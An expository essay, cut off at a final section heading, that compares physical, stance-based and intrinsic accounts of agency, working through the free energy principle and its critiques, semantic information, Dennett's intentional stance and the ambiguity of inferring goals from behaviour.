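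*Defining Agency* by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) requires, according to Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, that a system establish its own individuality, that it interact with its environment asymmetrically, and that norms govern the interaction. It does not require that the system reproduce. A bacterium makes the membrane that separates it from the water. It drives its own swimming, whereas a dead cell only drifts. Its movements can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the cell itself, because some keep it alive and others do not. A thermostat lacks individuality in this sense, since a factory made it and someone else repairs it.

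Barzegar and colleagues object that these conditions still rely on perception, action and norms, so they do not explain agency in purely physical terms. They propose that an agent is any information-processing system that models its surroundings and uses the model in later interactions. Sorting incoming information into categories is enough. This definition needs only a very thin notion of a norm, but they accept that four electrons could then form an agent, and in principle even one could, since it has both a position and a spin. The definition is neutral about what kind of thing the system is, so it does not support the claim that agents share a physical organisation.

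A defender of the physical view therefore needs a norm that can be derived from physics alone. Karl Friston and, separately, Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert have tried to derive one from the fact that some systems persist.

### The free energy principle, step by step

Friston, a neuroscientist, first presented the free energy principle as a theory of the brain and later applied it to anything that persists. Many theories in biology try to explain what things must do to exist. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) instead assume that a thing exists and ask what it must do.

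The argument starts with a system that keeps returning to a characteristic set of states, much as a person's temperature stays near 37°C. The system's state changes through a regular flow, which depends on the present state, and through random fluctuations. If the system lasts over some period, the probability of finding it in each state stays constant over that period, which is called a steady state. The surprisal of a state is −ln *p*, where *p* is its probability, so rare states such as a temperature of 42°C have high surprisal. Fluctuations constantly scatter the system towards rare states, and one part of the flow counteracts this by moving it towards states with lower surprisal. The rest of the flow circulates among equally probable states, as in the rhythm of breathing, and keeps the system out of thermodynamic equilibrium.

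Friston and colleagues next separate the thing from its surroundings by sorting all the variables into external, sensory, active and internal states. External states do not directly influence active or internal ones, and internal states do not directly influence sensory or external ones. In a single-celled organism, the internal states are the chemistry inside the cell, the sensory states are its surface, and the active states include the protein filaments beneath the surface. Under some further conditions, the sensory and active states form a Markov blanket, which means that once you know them, learning the internal states gives you no more information about the external ones.

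Each state of the blanket goes with a most likely internal state and a set of probabilities for the external states, so one can treat that internal state as a label for those probabilities. Suppose that when sugar occupies the receptors on a cell's surface, the level of some signalling molecule inside is usually high, and more sugar is usually nearby. A high level then corresponds to a distribution in which nearby sugar is likely. Friston and colleagues write this distribution as *q* and interpret it as a belief about the surroundings, which brings inference into the account.

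Free energy measures how well the belief and the thing's own state fit the steady state. If *w* stands for the external states and *z* for the thing's own states (sensory, active and internal), the free energy is

*F*(*z*) = Σ *q*(*w*) [−ln *p*(*w*, *z*)] − Σ *q*(*w*) [−ln *q*(*w*)],

where both sums run over the external states. In the first sum, *p*(*w*, *z*) is the steady-state probability of finding the world in *w* and the thing in *z* at the same time. This sum is the expected energy, or the average surprisal of the combination when *q* supplies the probabilities of *w*. The second sum is the entropy of *q*, which is larger when *q* spreads its probability over more possibilities. The same quantity can also take the form

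*F*(*z*) = D[*q*(*w*) ‖ *p*(*w*|*z*)] − ln *p*(*z*).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far *q* is from the correct probabilities *p*(*w*|*z*). It is zero when they match and positive otherwise, so free energy is never lower than the last term, −ln *p*(*z*), which is the surprisal of the thing's own state.

For example, suppose sugar is near a cell half the time. It occupies a receptor 90 per cent of the time when it is near and 20 per cent of the time when it is not, or 55 per cent of the time overall. If we treat the receptor as the cell's whole state and sugar now occupies it, the surprisal is −ln 0.55 = 0.60, and the correct probability that sugar is near is 0.45/0.55, or 82 per cent. If *q* gives a 50 per cent chance that sugar is near, the divergence is 0.26 and the free energy is 0.86. If *q* gives 82 per cent, the divergence is zero and the free energy falls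 to 0.60. An empty receptor has a surprisal of 0.80, so the cell can also lower its free energy by swimming to where sugar will fill the receptor.

Friston and colleagues conclude that internal and active states change in ways that reduce free energy, as if the thing were inferring the state of its surroundings and acting on the result. But their exact version defines *q* as the correct distribution, so a belief of this kind cannot be mistaken. The divergence is then always zero, and free energy equals surprisal.

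They call the principle almost tautological and accept that no observation could falsify it as a mathematical statement. They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which lets you calculate a particular ball's path but does not tell you how to throw it. A specific model that applies the principle to an organism can still fail a test.

### Whether the derivation holds

Lancelot Da Costa, one of Friston's co-authors, recalls in his thesis, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), that he came to see the principle as a physicist's intuition that still lacked rigorous foundations, despite a decade of progress. Critics have looked closely for the gaps.

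Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, broke an early version of Friston's argument into six steps and found that three of them fail, partly because different papers had used two definitions of a Markov blanket. One was based on which variables directly influence which, and the other on which variables are statistically independent at steady state. Neither implies the other. One counterexample has one internal, one external, one sensory and one active variable, with no direct influence between the internal and external ones. Those two variables still have a correlation of about 0.15 given the sensory and active variables, which form the blanket. This correlation remains because the blanket's past states affected both variables, and its present state does not determine what those past states were.

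Friston had also claimed that for a system with a Markov blanket, one can always find a belief that depends only on the internal state and whose free energy the system's dynamics reduce. Biehl and colleagues constructed systems for which no such belief exists. Even when one exists, it can be arbitrarily far from the correct probabilities, so the internal states need not look as if they had inferred anything.

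In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) replied to an early version of this critique. They accepted some of its points but said that none undermined the principle. They conceded that the early papers had not stated that the principle applies only to blankets that arise from sparse influences, which means that a system must meet both definitions at once. They argued that the counterexamples do not have the form of flow that this condition requires. Biehl and colleagues assume both definitions in the final version of their paper and still find counterexamples to the original claim.

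This refutation does not apply to later versions of the principle, including the one set out above, because they tie the belief to the most likely internal state given the blanket, not to the actual internal state. Biehl and colleagues accept that their proofs do not cover this change, but they object that the most likely internal state depends on the blanket alone, and that the actual inside of the cell cannot predict the outside any better than the blanket can. It is then unclear why anyone should attribute the belief to the inside rather than to the blanket.

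Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, tested the conditions on the simplest systems that could meet them, in which all influences are linear and weak. They calculated how much dependence between the inside and the outside remains given the blanket when sensory and active states each act on both sides. With one variable of each kind, four influences of strength 0.1 and one unit of noise, the remaining dependence is about 0.005. The blanket is then nearly perfect, but the system and its surroundings hardly affect each other. Stronger influences generally increase the remaining dependence.

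Exact blankets need special arrangements, such as influences that run one way round a circle or are equally strong in both directions. The principle also requires that the circulating part of the flow not cross the boundary, which again takes a high degree of symmetry. Aguilera and colleagues doubt that living things meet these conditions, because organisms exchange matter and energy with their surroundings asymmetrically.

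They also questioned whether the principle predicts what an individual system will do. The free energy gradient describes a flow averaged over many histories that share the same blanket state, but a real system's behaviour depends on its own history. Similarly, even if organisms maximise their fitness on average, you could not use this to predict what one animal will do next. In simulations, a variable that followed the average flow drifted away from the real one, even when the fluctuations were tiny. With weak influences, the two agree only if there are no fluctuations and the agent observes its environment without being able to affect it, in which case it is hardly an agent.

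Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, welcomed this critique but argued that it misinterprets surprisal and free energy, especially where each reaches its minimum. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, found two of the critique's main derivations largely correct but not fatal to the free energy principle. Sakthivadivel agreed that a principle about momentary states does not suit certain simple systems, and conjectured that a version about whole paths would suit them better.

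Friston and colleagues include such a version in their 2022 paper. A path is the history of a variable over some period. If the inside and the outside influence each other only through the blanket, their paths are independent given the blanket's path and where everything started. This doesn't require assuming a steady state. It also avoids the leak that Biehl and colleagues found, because the blanket's path includes past states that can't be inferred from its present state.

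### How common blankets are

Blankets are very easy to find when they are defined over paths. Most physical influences pass from neighbour to neighbour, so almost any region of space has a surface layer that carries whatever goes in or out. A cubic centimetre in the middle of a boulder has one, and so does the left half of a pond. The path version of the principle therefore seems to fit nearly everything, though the version for momentary states seems to fit few living things.

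A blanket also need not be a physical barrier. Aguilera and colleagues mention that activity in the retina and the state of the muscles that move the eye could mediate between the brain's visual areas and an object across the room. That blanket does not follow a membrane. Showing that a blanket is an agent's boundary would require a further fact about it, such as that the cell builds and repairs it.

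In their 2020 reply, Friston and colleagues accept this breadth and find a cycle of perception and action in anything that exists and has a Markov blanket. That may be acceptable in a theory of things, but a theory of agents has to explain how a bacterium differs from a boulder. The 2022 paper adds the restriction that a thing's internal states and active states must each outnumber its sensory states, which limits the principle to large things with non-trivial internal dynamics. This appears to exclude a thermostat described by one temperature reading, one bend in its metal strip and one switch. But the counts change if the description includes every atom in the strip, so the exclusion depends on how much detail an observer chooses to include.

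### Information that a system needs in order to persist

Mutual information counts every correlation between a system and its surroundings, whether or not it makes any difference to the system. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define semantic information as the part that the system needs in order to keep existing. A boulder fails this test because, although its temperature carries information about the weather, it does not need that information to keep existing.

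To measure it, a researcher divides the world into a system and an environment and chooses a time span. The system's viability, *V*, is the negative of its entropy at the end of that span. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium, so if the entropy is high, the cell is very probably dead. The researcher then compares two cases. In one, the system and environment start out correlated as they really are. In the other, the researcher pairs systems with environments at random and lets the same physical laws run. The value of the information is

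Δ*V* = *V*(actual) − *V*(scrambled).

Moving boulders to different fields does not make them crumble any faster over the next year, so their information has almost no value. Birds that have hidden food in a forest can no longer find it if someone moves them, and more of them die.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert work through a model with five places in a row. Food lies in one of them at random, and an agent starts in the middle with a record of where the food is. It walks towards the recorded place and eats if it comes within one step of the food. The record carries log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits.

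If a random place replaces the record, the agent eats at once when the food is in place 2, 3 or 4. When the food is in place 1, the agent eats only if it follows the random record to place 1 or 2, which has a probability of 2/5. The probability is the same for food in place 5. The chance of eating falls from 1 to 3/5 + (2/5 × 2/5) = 0.76. Agents that miss the food starve, and in the model a dead agent has far more possible states than a live one. After five steps, viability is 22.1 bits lower with the random record than with the original.

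Some of the 2.32 bits make no difference, because the agent does not need to distinguish between the three middle places. A cruder record that gave only "place 1", "one of the middle three" or "place 5" would keep every agent alive. These options have probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. Their entropy, 1.37 bits, is the amount of semantic information, which is the least information that preserves the agent's full viability.

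The framework also connects information with energy. Acquiring one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of work. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a hamburger that contains a million joules and is in one of two places, and a system that has time to visit only one of them. The bit that identifies the right place increases the energy the system obtains by half a million joules on average.

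*E. coli* collects information as it swims, so for cases like this they scramble the continuing flow of information from the environment instead of the starting correlation. *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) applies this method to a simulated forager with a food sensor. Adding noise to the sensor removed information without affecting the forager's survival up to a threshold, beyond which more noise shortened its life. Bartlett and colleagues report similar thresholds in Daisy-World, a model of a planet whose living things regulate its climate, and in networks of coupled oscillators. They also discuss proposed experiments with synthetic cells and self-copying molecules.

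Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that the more semantic information something has, the more it counts as an autonomous agent. On this view, agency is a matter of degree and doesn't require an internal model, so a cell could be an agent without the architecture that Wentworth and Altair look for.

The main difficulty is that the researcher has to choose the viability function, the boundary of the system, the time span and the starting conditions, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge. Low entropy is also an imperfect measure of survival, since a human who somehow turned into a rhinoceros would still have low entropy. They reply that a viability function is less arbitrary than most goals, because it applies to any physical system and an agent must nearly always persist to achieve anything else. They also suggest searching for the boundary and time span that give the most semantic information,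 which might identify agents automatically, but they left this for future work.

Bartlett and colleagues, including Kolchinsky, make the stronger claim that viability emerges from the system's own dynamics rather than being imposed from outside. Their examples are a system's ability to resist equilibrium and to avoid a death-like state. But someone still has to choose between these measures, which may give different results.

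Persistence is also the wrong goal for some apparent agents. The homing torpedo in Rosenblueth and colleagues' essay destroys itself if it succeeds, so scrambling its information about the target would make it last longer. Pacific salmon return to the river where they hatched, spawn and die. Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat information that shortens a system's existence as a sign of pathological behaviour, as in a mutant bacterium that swims away from food, but that description doesn't fit the torpedo or the salmon. Their measure of the amount of semantic information counts bits that raise or lower viability, so the torpedo could still rank as an agent on that measure. A defender could also say that the salmon's lineage persists, but the apparent agent is the individual fish that swims upstream.

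### Flames, storms and machines

Flames and hurricanes are difficult cases because they help keep themselves going. A hurricane runs on heat that passes from a warm sea to the cold air above, and its winds increase the evaporation that feeds it. A candle flame melts the wax it burns. Both keep a stable form while matter flows through them.

Kauffman's definition requires an agent to reproduce itself and carry out a work cycle, which excludes both hurricanes and flames. A hurricane is a heat engine whose air goes through something close to a work cycle, but it does not make more hurricanes. Flames can light other flames, but they have no working parts that return to a starting condition. Hurricanes and flames are harder to exclude under the free energy principle. Over an hour or so, each can come close to a steady state. Each also has an outer layer that could serve as a Markov blanket, and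 enough molecules to meet a required minimum number of internal states.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert discuss hurricanes. If someone could move hurricanes around the Caribbean in summer, always to places with warm water below and cool air above, an hour later they would be about as strong as if nobody had moved them. Their information about their surroundings therefore has little value. The same should be true of candle flames, since a flame burns equally well in any room with still air. The result depends on the range of surroundings, because a hurricane weakens over land and a flame goes out under water. But it shows a real difference between these systems and a bacterium, which has to keep sensing where the food is and change course to reach it.

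A machine could pass this test without being alive, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow that robots might be autonomous agents. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, may return to its dock when its battery runs low. If someone scrambles its record of where the dock is, it stops in the middle of the floor. That record is very valuable if viability means staying charged, but almost worthless if viability means low entropy, because a robot with a flat battery stays in one piece for years. A bacterium without energy soon falls apart, so information that helps it get energy is valuable by both measures.

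Chess programs fit every version of the physical view less well than the robot does. A program that loses every game lasts as long as one that wins, and it neither builds nor repairs the computer that runs it. A defender can accept this result and say that the goal of winning belongs to the programmer, but self-maintenance still does not explain how the program reaches that goal against a skilled opponent who is trying to stop it.

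## The view that agency depends on how a system is described

Chess programs, which fit the physical view poorly, were the opening example for a third view. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its next move. The player could take the physical stance and work out the move from the state of the circuits and the laws of nature, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. The player could also take the design stance, following the steps of the program and assuming that every part works as intended. By 1971, the best programs were too complex for even their designers to predict this way. The player can still take the intentional stance and assume that the computer has certain information about the board and goals such as checkmate, and will choose the best move given both.

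An intentional system is anything whose behaviour someone can predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it, so a thing is an intentional system only in relation to a person trying to predict it. Dennett thought the question of whether a chess computer really has beliefs and desires was misplaced, because calling them something else would not change any step of the calculation. He considered the choice of stance pragmatic. The computer's opponent takes the intentional stance, a programmer who wants to improve it takes the design stance, and a repairer who finds it flooded takes the physical stance. Moving from the physical to the design stance, or from the design to the intentional stance, makes prediction easier but adds a way to fail. Design-stance predictions go wrong if a part breaks, and intentional predictions also go wrong if the program plays badly.

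The intentional stance should work wherever we have reason to expect good design. Suppose travellers find a planet whose inhabitants look like nothing on Earth. If natural selection has shaped the inhabitants, they will mostly respond to common events in ways that help them survive and reproduce. Once the travellers know what is dangerous and useful there, they can work out which goals and information the inhabitants should have, and use these to predict their behaviour. The travellers do not need to know what the inhabitants are made of or how their insides work.

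### Why the patterns are real

*Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991) argues that even if agency depends on who is predicting, a thing is not an agent merely because someone cares to treat it as one. Dennett's example is a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the picture shows five black bars. A random process then changes some of the dots. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. The alternative is to describe the bars and list the exceptions. If 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, the most efficient list of exceptions takes about 73 bits. At 25 per cent it takes about 730, and at 50 per cent it takes the full 900, so mentioning the bars makes the description no shorter. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

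He then applied the criterion to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is switched on or stays on, and every other cell is off. Mathematicians have proved that some arrangements of cells work as a general-purpose computer, so one of them could play chess against itself. By one estimate, a self-copying machine that contains such a computer would need about 10¹³ cells. Someone who knew only the rule could predict the chess-playing arrangement perfectly, but would have to update trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps to find the next move. Someone who recognised the chess game could often guess the move in their head, but would sometimes be wrong.

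Dennett's view differs from the claim that agency is arbitrary because the observer does not decide whether looking for a pattern makes prediction easier. The observer decides only which pattern to look for and how many errors to tolerate. Astrologers also see an elaborate system of patterns, but Dennett notes that although people have got rich by selling these patterns to others, nobody has done so by betting on them.

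Robert Nozick imagined an extraterrestrial that could calculate every physical cause and effect and would not need the intentional stance. According to *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, Dennett held that anyone who never takes the higher stances misses something real. In chess, for example, a player may push a rook, call out the move or send it by post. A being that tracked only particles would predict all three events without noticing that they are the same move.

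Dennett also denied that a real pattern of belief and desire needs a matching mechanism. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that talk of beliefs and desires could succeed only if the brain contained beliefs as definite structures, like sentences in an inner language. Dennett replied with a second way to make the bars, which scatters black dots most thickly around five centre lines, leaving blurred edges. It then repeatedly picks three dots at random and turns them all the colour of the majority. Fairly sharp bars appear, although no step contains an instruction to print ten black dots and then ten white ones. Selection can produce regularities in behaviour similarly. A bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them, and an animal's behaviour may conform to principles of good reasoning in the same sense. A mouse, a person and a chess program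 could therefore all show the pattern without sharing any internal organisation.

### Four choices behind a judgement of agency

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue that measuring a system's agency requires first making several choices, which together they call a reference frame. They split the three conditions in *Defining Agency* (2009), individuality, asymmetry and norms, into four properties and argue that each property depends on a choice.

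The first property is individuality, which depends on where someone draws the system's boundary. Niels Bohr's example was a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on what the person is doing with it. In a learning program, the boundary might enclose a neural network and its random number generator, or only the network's last few layers. Abel and colleagues cite a proof that the optimal policy can change with this choice. In the heater example, the output is a switch position if the boundary encloses only the metal strip, and warmth if it also encloses the heater.

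A system must also be the source of its own actions. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. Making this distinction precise requires a causal model, and whether a system counts as the source can depend on which variables the model includes. One algorithm finds agents in causal models, and its designers acknowledge that its results can depend on this choice of variables.

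The third property is having goals. Abel and colleagues point out that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C could have the goal of doing so, and that a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Dismissing these goals as meaningless requires a further principle, such as Dennett's rule that attributing a goal to a system must be useful.

Finally, a system must adapt to what it observes. The thermostat rule seems adaptive because it switches the heater on when the room gets cold, but it also seems fixed because it always responds to cold the same way. Whether it is adaptive depends on which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

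Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames, and a proof, to later work. One weakness of the argument is that it treats four different kinds of choice alike. Two people who draw different boundaries may be talking about different objects. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their case does not rest on boundaries alone. But choosing what counts as adaptive looks like choosing what a word means. The thermostat's outputs are the same whatever anyone means by "adaptive", just as a person's height is the same whatever standard is used for "tall". A more exact definition would remove this part of agency's dependence on the frame. Goals are harder, because formal results show that they remain ambiguous even when the terms are defined exactly.

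### Descriptions that fit any behaviour

A representation theorem shows that if choices meet certain conditions, the choices can be described as maximising some quantity. The best known is Leonard Savage's, from 1954. Suppose a person can rank any two options, never ranks options in a circle, and, when comparing two options, ignores circumstances in which both would turn out the same. If the person's preferences also meet some more technical conditions, there are probabilities for events and utilities for outcomes such that the person always prefers the option with the higher expected utility.

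According to the theorem, the person chooses as if they had those probabilities and utilities. They need not calculate anything, which is why Wentworth would not count such results as evidence of structure. The probabilities also depend on assuming that a prize is worth the same whatever happens. Suppose someone is indifferent between winning a coat if tomorrow is cold and winning it if tomorrow is warm. They may consider cold and warm weather equally likely and value the coat equally in each. Or they may consider warm weather twice as likely and value the coat twice as much in the cold. If they value every prize twice as much in the cold, their choices will be exactly the same as in the first case.

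Savage's conditions rule out some behaviour, such as choosing apples over pears, pears over plums, and plums over apples. But these choices are circular only if an apple counts as the same outcome each time. If "an apple when there were pears" and "an apple when there were plums" are different outcomes, the choices are no longer circular. An observer who may divide outcomes as finely as they like can make any behaviour look consistent.

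Any policy can also be described as maximising some reward. Suppose someone tosses a coin once for each state of the room to decide whether the heater will be on or off in that state, and then follows the resulting rule. This maximises a reward that is 1 for doing what the rule prescribes and 0 for doing anything else. If the person instead tosses a new coin at every step, their policy maximises a reward that is always zero, as every policy does. Knowing only that a system maximises some reward is therefore uninformative unless the allowed rewards are limited.

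### One policy and two opposite goals

Real agents make mistakes, which adds another ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer who knows a person's complete policy could work out what the person wants. They split the explanation of a policy into a reward function, which scores each action in each state, and a planner, which is any procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. Without assumptions about the planner, every reward function is compatible with every policy, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always return the same policy.

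The thermostat rule gives a more interesting case. This table lists the probability that the room will be mild at the next step.

| State now | Heater on | Heater off | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 0.9 | 0 | on |
| mild | 0.4 | 0.7 | off |
| hot | 0 | 0.5 | off |

Suppose the planner picks the action with the highest reward, and the reward for an action is the probability in the table, so the goal is a mild room. The planner then follows the thermostat rule, turning the heater on in a cold room, because 0.9 is more than 0, and off in the other two states.

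Now suppose the system wants the room to be anything but mild. The reward is minus the probability in the table, and the planner always picks the action with the lowest reward. In a cold room the rewards are −0.9 for "on" and 0 for "off", so it picks "on". In a mild room they are −0.4 and −0.7, and in a hot room they are 0 and −0.5, so it picks "off" in both and again follows the thermostat rule.

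Testing the system in other rooms would not distinguish the two explanations, because the two sign changes cancel in every environment. For example, if someone reverses the wiring and both planners know about it, both swap the buttons.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for short descriptions does not help choose between these explanations, because the second needs only a few extra instructions to reverse the signs. A third explanation combines a reward that is always zero with a planner that returns the thermostat rule whatever the reward. Each pair of planner and reward is enough to calculate the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy's shortest description, and the third pair is barely longer than that.

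They also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation most people would accept for a person's behavior is much longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An observer who looked for the shortest explanation would therefore tend to pass over the sensible one. These results assume a reasonable programming language, in which steps such as reversing a sign take few instructions. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol, and there is no generally accepted definition of "reasonable".

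This result weakens Dennett's position less than it might seem. If the shortest description of a chess program's policy is "play the move most likely to win", then the explanation with zero reward must contain the same phrase in its planner. Mentioning winning still helps to compress the behaviour, so the pattern is still there. But compression cannot settle whether the program wants to win or its planner merely aims at winning regardless of what the program wants.

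An opponent doesn't need to know which explanation is right, since they all predict the same moves, but someone who wants to help does. For example, a helper who accepted the perverse explanation of the thermostat would open the windows in winter. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people routinely judge what others want, and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that nobody could learn these assumptions from observation alone.

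### When a machine's states can count as beliefs

These explanations start from behaviour, but Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that the observer knows how the machine works inside. They ask whether its physical states can consistently stand for beliefs. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which the decision-maker cannot see everything. It has hidden states, actions, observations, rewards, and probabilities that connect them.

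An interpretation map assigns each internal state of the machine a set of probabilities for the hidden states. The map must meet two conditions. When an input moves the machine to a new internal state, the new state's probabilities must be the result of updating the old ones on that input by Bayes' theorem. The machine's output in each state must also be the best action for someone who has those beliefs and wants the reward.

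The controller that has to find out whether its heater's switch works backwards might start in a state that stands for a 50 per cent chance of reversed wiring. It presses "on" in a cold room and the temperature does not rise, which happens one time in ten with normal wiring and always with reversed wiring. The next internal state must stand for a chance of 1/(1 + 0.1), or 91 per cent, and the state after a second failure must stand for 99 per cent. A machine that stayed in its starting state after the first failure could not have this interpretation, because one state cannot stand for both 50 and 91 per cent. In Biehl and Virgo's example, the internal state is a number between 0 and 1 that serves directly as a probability. It moves from 0.5 to 0.648 after one input and to 0.12 after the other, as Bayes' theorem requires under the model they assign to it.

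The beliefs must be consistent but need not be correct. For example, a controller may update perfectly on the assumption that switches are sometimes reversed, even in a town where they never are. The test therefore allows for mistaken beliefs, unlike the exact version of the free energy principle. It also compares an interpretation with the machine's workings, whereas Dennett's test depends on whether the interpretation makes prediction easier. Virgo, Biehl and others used similar ideas in a 2025 theorem about regulators.

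The conditions are very strict in one respect, because they require exact Bayesian updating and optimal action, which real organisms are unlikely to achieve. Biehl and Virgo offer their definition as an example of how one could define agency, and do not claim that all agents are rational.

The conditions are very loose in another respect. Any machine without random parts meets both of them if it is interpreted as being certain about a hidden variable that always matches its own internal state, and as being rewarded for whatever output it produces in that state. The jammed heater can therefore be interpreted as an agent that prefers to be on. The conditions limit which decision problems fit a given machine, but at least one always fits a machine without random parts. Biehl and Virgo therefore apply the word "agent" to the machine and the decision problem together, not to the machine alone.

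### The comparison with velocity

The term "reference frame" comes from physics, where an object's velocity depends on the frame used to measure it. A passenger walking forward at 1 metre per second on a train travelling at 30 has a velocity of 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. People do not conclude from this that motion is unreal. In a given frame, a claim about velocity is true or false, and a simple rule converts velocities from one frame to another. Some facts, such as whether two trains collide, are the same in every frame.

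Agency fits the first part of this comparison, because there is a right answer to whether a thermostat is an agent once a boundary, a set of variables and a standard for what counts as a goal are chosen. Converting between frames is more difficult. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner converts one explanation of a policy into another that makes the same predictions, but Abel and colleagues give no general rule for converting one frame to another and no list of facts on which all frames agree.

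The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to rival temperature scales. Dennett thought the analogy was flawed because rival interpretations can lead to different predictions, while thermometers that differ only in their scales cannot. He imagined two observers, Brown and Jones, who ascribe similar but not identical beliefs and desires to a woman named Ella. Their predictions sometimes differ, and Brown may even predict that she will kill herself when Jones does not. Each expects some errors and dismisses them as noise, and over many predictions both do much better than chance. If neither can find a pattern in the errors that would improve their account, Dennett saw no deeper fact that would make one of them right about what Ella really believes. If such cases exist, agency depends on a description more deeply than velocity does, though Dennett argued only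 that they are possible.

Some descriptions are much better than others. An account of Ella would be wrong if every bet based on it lost, or if it survived only because a strange new belief was added after each failure. Millhouse (2021) proposes a further test of how difficult it is to interpret the physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If the pattern is real, a short program should be able to calculate the interpretation. For example, a short program can read a chess computer's memory and print the position on the board. A program could also match a boulder's hourly temperatures to the moves of a famous game, but it would have to list every move and would not help predict the boulder's next temperature.

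This test does not remove every empty interpretation. The jammed heater's supposed belief matches its internal state exactly, so the program that calculates the belief is as short as a program can be. Dennett's criterion does rule out this interpretation, because saying that the heater wants to be on is no shorter than saying that it is on. Abel and colleagues suggest predictive or explanatory power as a possible principle for choosing frames, but say it is unclear which principles are defensible.

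### Agency as intrinsic

Defenders of an intrinsic account deny that an observer draws the boundary. *Transforming Agency* (2024), which compares large language models with living agents, uses the same 2009 definition as Abel and colleagues but emphasises that the system must mark itself off from its surroundings, as a bacterium does. On this account, an observer who draws the bacterium's boundary somewhere else is mistaken. This reply to the boundary argument works better for cells than for companies or chess programs, which do not build a membrane.

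Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) take up a related worry in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*. If it takes an outside agent to distinguish a system from its surroundings, then another agent is needed to identify that one, and so on in an infinite regress. Dennett's criterion avoids the regress because a shorter description can exist even if nobody finds it. But Ohmura and colleagues also want to explain how an action starts inside an agent. They think this is impossible with models like Biehl and Virgo's, which treat the agent and its environment as two machines of the same kind.

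Their alternative has two levels. The lower level consists of continuous physical quantities, such as the strengths of connections between neurons. These quantities determine a set of functions, and the upper level contains equations that the functions should satisfy. In a simple case, X doubles a number, Y adds 3, and the equation requires the same result in either order. Starting from 5, adding first gives 16 and doubling first gives 13, an error of 3. The lower level adjusts the quantities until the error disappears, for example by reducing what Y adds to 0. Activity then stops until the upper level switches to another equation, perhaps one that requires X applied twice to equal Y, which creates a new error and starts a new action. A separate law controls these switches, and Ohmura and colleagues identify this law with the "I" that begins an act.

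Ohmura and colleagues prove that if the lower level alone fixed everything at the upper level, the upper level would have no causal power of its own. Their model avoids this because the choice of equation can change independently of the lower level. But any physical machine has to store the current equation somewhere, perhaps in a chip or a group of neurons, and the model defines that store as outside the lower level. If a modeller includes it, a single set of physical laws again determines everything the machine does. The independence of the "I" therefore depends on how someone divides up the machine, the sort of choice an intrinsic account was supposed to avoid. Ohmura and colleagues also concede that it is not yet fully clear how a system determines meaningful goals for itself.

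### Predicting behaviour in new situations

Ohmura and colleagues raise a stronger objection by distinguishing between predicting what a system does and finding the mechanism that causes it. The difference shows up in unfamiliar conditions. In an ordinary house, "it wants the room to be mild" describes the metal strip and the engineer's planning controller equally well. If someone then reverses the wiring and gives the controller a corrected table of how the room responds, only the controller keeps the room mild, so the description no longer fits the strip. An observer could not have predicted from their earlier behaviour which system would fail.

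Dennett explained the success of the intentional stance by natural selection. If a mouse can see a cat beside one hole and cheese beside another, people expect it to go for the cheese, even if they know nothing about its training. Selection explains why such predictions succeed in situations like those the mouse's ancestors faced. It gives less reason to expect success in situations unlike any of those, where evolved responses can fail, as when moths circle electric lamps. If a system does pursue the same goal in new circumstances, something inside it must carry over from the old ones.

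The two ways of printing bars raise the same issue. Dennett acknowledged that they leave slightly different traces, because the first nearly always puts an edge exactly ten dots along and the second sometimes puts it at nine or eleven. He thought it could be rational to ignore the difference and just describe the bars. That is reasonable for someone who will only see more pictures of the same kind, but someone who wants to know what either process would do with wider paper has to find out how it works. Dennett could accept that every system that adapts to new conditions has some mechanism for doing so, and still deny that the mechanism is the same in all of them.

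## The view that agents are a family with no common core

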